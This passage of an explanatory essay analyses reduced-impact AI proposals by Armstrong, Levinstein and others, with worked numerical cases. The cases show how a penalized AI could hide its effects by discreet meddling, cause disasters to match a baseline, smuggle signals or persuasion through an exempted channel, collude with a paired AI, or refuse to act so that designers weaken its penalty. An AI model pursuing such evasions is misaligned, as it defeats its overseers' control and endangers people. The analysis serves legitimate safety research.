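In place of the sneeze, wedrifid and Yudkowsky proposed two cases whose effects the AI can predict. Christiano's general reply is that the AI can always do nothing, so it will never choose a plan whose expected penalty exceeds the most it can gain under u. That reply has to be tested against these two cases.

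Take the researcher whose relationship ends because of the AI's answer. Suppose that she and her partner would have separated with probability 0.3 anyway, that the answer makes it certain, and that P can still tell in year 50 whether they did. The total variation distance is then 0.7. With μ at 2, the options score as follows:

- If the AI stays silent, it scores 0.
- If it answers and leaves the couple alone, it scores 0.99 − 1.4 = −0.41.
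- If it answers and discreetly brings the chance of separation back to 0.3, leaving a distance of 0.05 from its meddling, it scores 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89.
- If it answers and takes over the planet to reunite them, it scores about −1.

Christiano's reply rules out the takeover if P detects it, but P might not if the AI had 49 years to restore everything. The reply doesn't rule out the discreet meddling, which is the best plan available. A bounded goal limits the size of the interventions an AI will make to hide its effects, but still allows small ones.

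The reply also depends on the AI foreseeing the problem. Suppose it answers first and learns about the separation the next day. It can no longer stay silent, so it compares only ways of dealing with what it has done. If R has no upper limit and the unforeseen consequences carry a penalty of 500, a drastic plan that reduces the penalty to 400 is an improvement, although the AI would never have accepted either figure before it answered. Overwriting its mind after an hour removes most of this danger, because the AI is no longer there to learn about the separation.

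In wedrifid's case, the oracle, a question-answering AI, foresees that the new energy technology will lead to one of several very different futures. It reasons that refusing to answer would probably be worse, because a refusal would show the researchers how significant the answer is. Its train of thought ends in "BOOM!" because it has no harmless option left and has been instructed to change as little as possible.

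Whether Christiano's reply holds here depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a randomly blanked output, as in Armstrong's 2012 version, refusing carries no penalty, so the oracle refuses and the researchers lose an answer. But suppose a light on the door shows whether the AI is running. People would then learn something from a running oracle's blank that they wouldn't learn from a blocked signal, so silence has a penalty too. If the penalty is 5 for silence, 8 for answering and 4 for some violent way of removing the evidence, the oracle will choose the violent option.

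The reply gives no protection when the harm is already part of the off-world. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose work makes a disaster caused by another AI less likely, and which then builds randomised generators of dangerous AIs to raise the probability again. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 30 per cent in the off-world and the AI's help would lower it to 10 per cent. The distance is 0.2, so with μ at 2 the AI's penalty is 0.4. It can avoid almost all of that penalty by causing a disaster itself in two out of every nine cases that would otherwise end well. The futures then match the off-world, with the same proportion of disasters, and are not unusual under P.

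## Getting useful work from an AI bound by the test

The AI's task so far has mostly been to make a paperclip that nobody notices. But people would want a powerful AI for jobs with obvious results. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of an approaching comet. People have a laser but lack the data to aim it, so they ask the AI for the coordinates.

The Earth survives if the AI answers, but the comet almost certainly hits if the gas blocks its signal. That difference gives P nearly the best possible evidence, so an AI with a heavy penalty would send nothing and let the comet hit. Armstrong describes the penalty on its own as "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". Adding a goal doesn't help much, because for most values of μ he expects the AI either to still do nothing or to pursue its goal as if there were no penalty. He finds it unclear what happens in between.

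### Lowering the penalty step by step

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and reduce it until the AI does something useful. The designers don't know the right value, so they don't know how large their steps should be. They might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and on the next step pass straight over the safe range into the dangerous one.

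Whether μ has a safe range depends on how the penalties compare. Suppose doing nothing has no penalty and scores 0, a harmless plan has u = 0.99 and penalty r, and a takeover has u = 1 and a larger penalty T. The AI prefers the harmless plan to doing nothing if μ is below 0.99/r, and prefers it to the takeover if μ is above 0.01/(T − r). The safe values of μ lie between these limits.

| Takeover's penalty divided by the harmless plan's (T/r) | Highest safe μ divided by the lowest |
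|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 99,000 |
| 10 | 891 |
| 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 1.02 | 2 |
| 1.01 or less | no safe value |

Designers who halve μ at each step can't miss a range that spans a factor of 891, but they can step over one that spans less than a factor of two. For a paperclip that nobody notices, r is tiny and the range is wide. The range is much narrower for a success that everybody notices. If R is the total variation distance, a noticed success and a takeover both get the maximum penalty of 1, so the AI does nothing while μ is above 1 and prefers the takeover once μ falls below 1.

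The AI might also influence the tuning. A reader of the 2013 post suggested that it could refuse to act, as a player in a bargaining game refuses a low offer, to make the designers lower the penalty for the next version. By the time a version acted, the penalty might be too small to restrain it. Armstrong thought his method for breaking acausal trade, or a variant of it, could prevent this. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't. They consider it an open problem to turn even a correct impact penalty into a satisfactory constraint.

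Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest keeping the penalty high but exempting the benefit the designers want. Designers usually know what that benefit is, even if they can't list every harm.

### A message that the penalty ignores

For the comet, the benefit is a set of coordinates. Armstrong designates one wire as the AI's output channel and calls the message on it O. P then has to judge whether the AI ran when it already knows what the message was:

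R = E′[ P(S | X, O, b) / P(S | ¬X, O, b) ]

The total evidence, from the message and the slice together, is a product of two ratios:

P(S, O | X, b) / P(S, O | ¬X, b) = [ P(O | X, b) / P(O | ¬X, b) ] × [ P(S | X, O, b) / P(S | ¬X, O, b) ]

The left-hand bracket is the evidence in the message itself, which is huge if the message makes sense. The right-hand bracket is any further evidence the slice gives an observer who has read the message, and the penalty uses only the right-hand bracket.

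The denominator assumes that the AI never started but the message arrived anyway. To make this possible, the designers connect the wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations type out a message if the AI's signal fails. If the coordinates are 20 binary digits long, the gas will type the right ones about once in a million attempts. In those futures the laser vaporises the comet and people celebrate, just as they do if the AI sends the coordinates. The rescue is therefore no longer evidence that the AI was on, so the AI can bring it about without penalty. If the AI also covers the planet in factories, the penalty is enormous, because the factories appear only in futures with the AI.

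Exempting a channel from the test works only if people learn about the AI through that channel alone. If somebody looks into the AI's room, they see evidence the AI's message doesn't account for. Armstrong mentions that designers could add a video feed of the AI at work to the exempted channel, but warns that filming it isn't safe.

Daniel Dewey, who has written about how AIs could learn values, found a flaw in the formula. Suppose the message is 100 characters (800 bits) long. The gas would produce that particular message about once in 10^241 attempts. If there is also one chance in 10^50 that something else, such as a cosmic ray, started the AI after the gas had blocked its signal, then a sensible message would almost certainly mean that the AI was running. The baseline would contain the AI, as it does when people retry a failed start, and the AI could do in this world whatever it would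 be expected to do in the baseline under P.

Armstrong's correction replaces O in the denominator with Õ, which stands for the same message when the gas has typed it:

R = E′[ P(S | X, O, b) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, b) ]

The paper with Levinstein uses the plain O on both sides, so Dewey's objection applies to it. The objection matters much less for short messages. A one-in-a-million event is far more likely than a one-in-10^50 event, so if 20 correct digits arrive after a failed start, the gas almost certainly typed them.

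Even the correction may not be enough for long messages. A reader pointed out that the gas could have typed the message for some systematic reason. Perhaps aliens who can control chaos did it as a prank, or the AI is inside a simulation. These explanations are absurd but still more probable than one in 10^241. An AI that believed it was in a simulation of its immediate surroundings might not care what it did to the rest of the world. The reader suggested splitting a long question into many questions with one-digit answers. Another reader warned that AIs answering parts of a question could collude to produce the long message.

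The formula puts no limit on what the message does. The AI could aim the laser so that part of the comet destroys a city, or hide extra signals in the pulses that carry the coordinates. Armstrong agreed that the channel is "intrinsically unsafe" and that an AI could use it to take over "in the traditional way", for instance by persuading the people who read its messages. The method's benefit is that the designers have only one channel to guard.

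Keeping the message short helps to guard it. Suppose that the gas produces every message of k binary digits with equal probability, and that the AI affects the world only through its message. The probability of any event E if the AI runs is then at most

Σ P(E | message) = 2^k × P(E | ¬X)

where the sum covers all 2^k messages. A one-digit answer can therefore at most double the probability of anything, compared with tossing a coin for the answer. One reader imagined an AI of this kind that would approve or reject plans for such things as space exploration. Twenty digits can multiply a probability by a million, so the coordinates that save the Earth leave the AI room to do something else very unlikely. The allowance also grows with use, because twenty one-digit answers give the AI as much choice as one answer with twenty digits.

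### A stand-in for the AI

Instead of a gas, the designers could put something in the box that gives sensible answers when the AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a person, a computer emulation of a human brain, a weaker AI, a chatbot, or a random selection of messages from the internet. A coherent answer is then no longer evidence that the AI ran. But the AI now does best by imitating the stand-in perfectly, so if the stand-in is a chatbot, people get a chatbot's answers.

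*Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015) argued against using brain emulations (WBEs) for this. Christiano replied that the most natural approach was to have the AI and a human each produce an output, and give the AI the goal of making the two indistinguishable to an evaluator. The evaluator would compare two messages, which is far easier than searching part of the future for traces of the AI. But an AI with that goal has no reason to give better answers than a person would.

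To get more than an imitation, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the success of the advice instead of its content. Suppose somebody wants to get rich on the stock market. If the AI is on, it recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if it is off, a random selector does. If the recommended stock later beats all the others, people announce that the advice was good. This announcement, A, replaces O in the penalty. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is low but not bizarre.

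This works very well if the AI only forecasts and its forecasts are perfect. Let p be a particular stock's chance of coming out on top. The random selector picks the winner one time in 1,000 whichever stock wins, so among the futures without the AI in which people make the announcement, this stock wins in a fraction p. The AI always picks the winner, so the fraction with the AI is also p. Among these futures, then, which stock wins is no evidence that the AI was switched on. If the AI instead made its stock win by ruining the other 999 companies, an observer could tell from the ruined companies that it had been on. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes an already possible success likely.

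A less accurate AI does worse. Suppose it always recommends the favourite, which has a 5 per cent chance of winning, and that P can predict this. After an announcement, the winner is certain to be the favourite if the AI was on, but only 5 per cent likely to be if it was off. The ratio is 20, even though the AI has only made a reasonable guess.

Conditioning on A also leaves out the futures in which the stock loses and nobody announces anything. The AI faces no penalty for what it does in those futures unless the designers make the same comparison for them.

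Announcements work best for tasks that have a fair chance of being done by luck. If the task is to cure cancer and the stand-in types random text, a false announcement is vastly more likely than a cure. The baseline would then consist almost entirely of worlds in which someone had made a mistake or staged a hoax. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn against making A, the announcement, the AI's goal, because the AI could then force people to make it.

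### Half an answer each

In the remaining proposal for saving the Earth, Armstrong and Levinstein assign the x-coordinate to one AI and the y-coordinate to another, with no exempted message. Each AI has its own switch and a goal that depends only on what happens if the other AI is off.

Suppose that each coordinate has 1,000 possible values and that a random one is sent when an AI is off. The x-AI assumes that the y-coordinate will be random, so the laser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting if the x-AI sends the correct x-coordinate, and about a 1 in a million chance if the x-AI is off. The total variation distance between these two cases is therefore about 0.001. If the penalty weight μ is 1 and the utility u of a correct coordinate is 0.99, the utility outweighs the penalty, so the x-AI sends the correct x-coordinate. The y-AI sends the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. If each switch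 fails 1 per cent of the time, both coordinates are right, and the laser hits, about 98 per cent of the time.

A reader extended the method to yes-or-no questions, which don't split into coordinates. The extension pairs a question Q with an unrelated problem H that the AIs can solve and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI sends the XOR of the two answers, which is "yes" if exactly one is yes. The other sends the answer to H. Each AI expects the other's message to be random, which would make its own message useless. People with both messages can work out the answer to Q.

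The weak point is that each AI is penalised only if the other is off, so it cares only about a situation that will almost certainly not happen. This does no harm if each AI sends a number and stops. But if the AIs are robots that can walk about and meet, each has to find some complicated explanation for why the other seems to be running. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the robots' behaviour as undefined at that point.

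In *high impact from low impact continued* (2015), Armstrong himself reported a "critical flaw". The x-AI could build a robot that sends the right coordinate if the y-AI is off and does something else if the y-AI is on. The robot must have low impact when the y-AI is off, because the x-AI's penalty only counts that case. When the y-AI is on, the robot could do anything, including take over the planet, without adding to the penalty.

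One response is to have each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", while assuming the other AI is off, and then apply them when the other is on. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also describes low impact under that assumption. People find this concept artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with "grue", an invented colour word that means, roughly, green until a certain date and blue afterwards. All the evidence before that date fits "grue" as well as "green".

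In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to limit the AIs to natural concepts and asked them to design the motivation of a robot that would aim the laser. He also made the problem milder by assuming that the laser is imperfect and the asteroid might miss the Earth anyway, so aiming correctly reduces the odds of a collision only about tenfold. This keeps the change in probability within the limits his method needs, but it means that the method as he left it doesn't cover the original case, in which the AI turns near-certain disaster into safety.

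Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected to the whole scenario in a comment on Armstrong's post announcing the paper. Kosoy argued that if people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, asking for the "correct x coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI may exploit an unintended way of influencing the world. Another reader replied that the asteroid was only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact.

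The reply is fair for this example, but it answers only the first half of the objection. The penalty discourages the x-AI from moving the asteroid to fit its coordinate, since P could detect that with the y-AI off, but it doesn't discourage effects that appear only when both AIs are on, as the robot example shows. The method is most convincing for problems that people can write down completely, but they may not need it for those problems.

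### A few extra paperclips

An AI can do some useful work without an exemption from the test. Armstrong imagines a constant stream of paperclips going into and out of the AI's room, with nobody keeping careful count. If the AI adds a few, P can't detect them 50 years later.

Suppose about a million clips pass through in a day, and the number varies by about 1,000 through chance. By the formula used earlier for the poison, m extra clips give an average likelihood ratio of e^(m²/1,000,000), which is about 1.01 for 100 extra clips and 2.7 for 1,000. The AI can therefore raise the output by 0.01% with almost no penalty, and by 0.1% with a moderate one. The number of extra clips it can hide grows only with the square root of the stream's size, so a stream 100 times as large hides ten times as many.

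Armstrong also mentions an AI that makes people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways. This would be worth far more than paperclips, but the noise that hides the AI's help could also hide extra deaths.

### What the loopholes cost

Rohin Shah, whose view Krakovna cited on AXRP, thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values) and safe (preventing every catastrophe) while still letting the AI do useful things. He expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties, and thinks that work on impact measures has mostly neglected usefulness.

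Armstrong's proposals mostly make the AI useful by giving up some safety or objectivity. With a large penalty weight μ and no exemptions, the test comes close to being objective and safe, but the AI isn't useful. The output channel makes the AI useful by exempting whatever passes through the wire, so the test no longer keeps that output safe. The announcement is less objective because people have to decide what counts as success. The paired AIs are useful because neither is penalized for their joint effect, but a series of low-impact AIs could do great harm in the same way. Only the proposal to let the AI make extra paperclips preserves nearly all of the test's safety and objectivity, but those paperclips have almost no value.

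Shah's claim is a judgement about difficulty rather than a proof, and some of these compromises are minor. Letting out twenty digits of coordinates makes only a small hole in the barrier around a superintelligence, and people can check that a laser is pointing at a comet. They couldn't check a long design for a new machine in the same way.

### Measures that need no future observer

Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers measured impact by what the AI could still achieve rather than by what an observer could detect. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares how easily the AI could reach each possible situation from its current one and from the baseline. The penalty is the total loss in reachability divided by the number of situations. For example, a robot that is in the kitchen or the hall and a vase that is whole or broken make four situations. If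 the robot breaks the vase, it can never return to the two situations with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, ignoring how long each situation takes to reach.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve. Q_i(a) is the best score it could still expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

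Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)| / Σ Q_i(∅)

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Suppose the AI has ten auxiliary goals, each with an expected score of 0.5, and can seize a factory that would raise every score to 0.9. The scores would rise by a total of 4 from a baseline of 5, so the penalty for seizing it is 4/5, or 0.8. Under relative reachability, there would be no penalty because there is no loss.

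These measures need no estimate of an ideal reasoner and no forecast of year 50, and researchers can calculate them exactly in small simulated worlds. They also solve much of the problem of noticed success. A dated notebook entry proves that the AI ran, but it doesn't change what the AI can do, so an AUP agent can make its paperclip in full view. (It would matter if people who read the entry became more likely to turn the AI off.)

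But AUP measures changes in the AI's abilities, and an AI that can take over whenever it likes gains little ability by doing so. Suppose that it could seize the factory on any day, and that waiting a day lowers each score by 1 per cent. Seizing the factory today would give it an expected score of 0.9 on each goal, and doing nothing today and seizing it tomorrow would give 0.891, so the penalty for seizing it today is only about 0.01. For the same reason, the AI could send the coordinates for the comet with little penalty on any day except the last. On the last day, doing nothing would ruin almost every auxiliary goal, so saving the Earth would have an enormous penalty.

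Both measures also refer to the AI's own abilities. As Naiff and Goel explain, an AI that may not gain power itself can build a second machine that does, or persuade a person to act for it. The detection test has no such gap, because the resulting factories would be evidence that the AI had been switched on, whoever built them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that these methods protect the agent's own future options and consider the people affected only indirectly.

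By 2025, researchers mostly treated these measures as parts of other work or precursors to it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as background to work on language-model agents that make changes nobody asked for. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures apply only to relatively simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent's environment to be observable.

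*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The paper ranks five goals and puts AUP fourth, below deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth, but above the task. Any change in the auxiliary scores outweighs the whole task reward, so nobody has to find a μ that balances the two. But the AI then does only tasks that leave the auxiliary scores unchanged, so its usefulness depends on which auxiliary goals the designers choose.

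Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the lack of a principled way to set the penalty's weight as one of AUP's main limitations. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the weight λ after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a complete failure raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so λ settles where about one action in 20 fails. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate. The method suits agents that make many small mistakes that people can see and survive. In the case Armstrong had in mind, a single mistake could be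 a takeover, after which nobody could raise λ.
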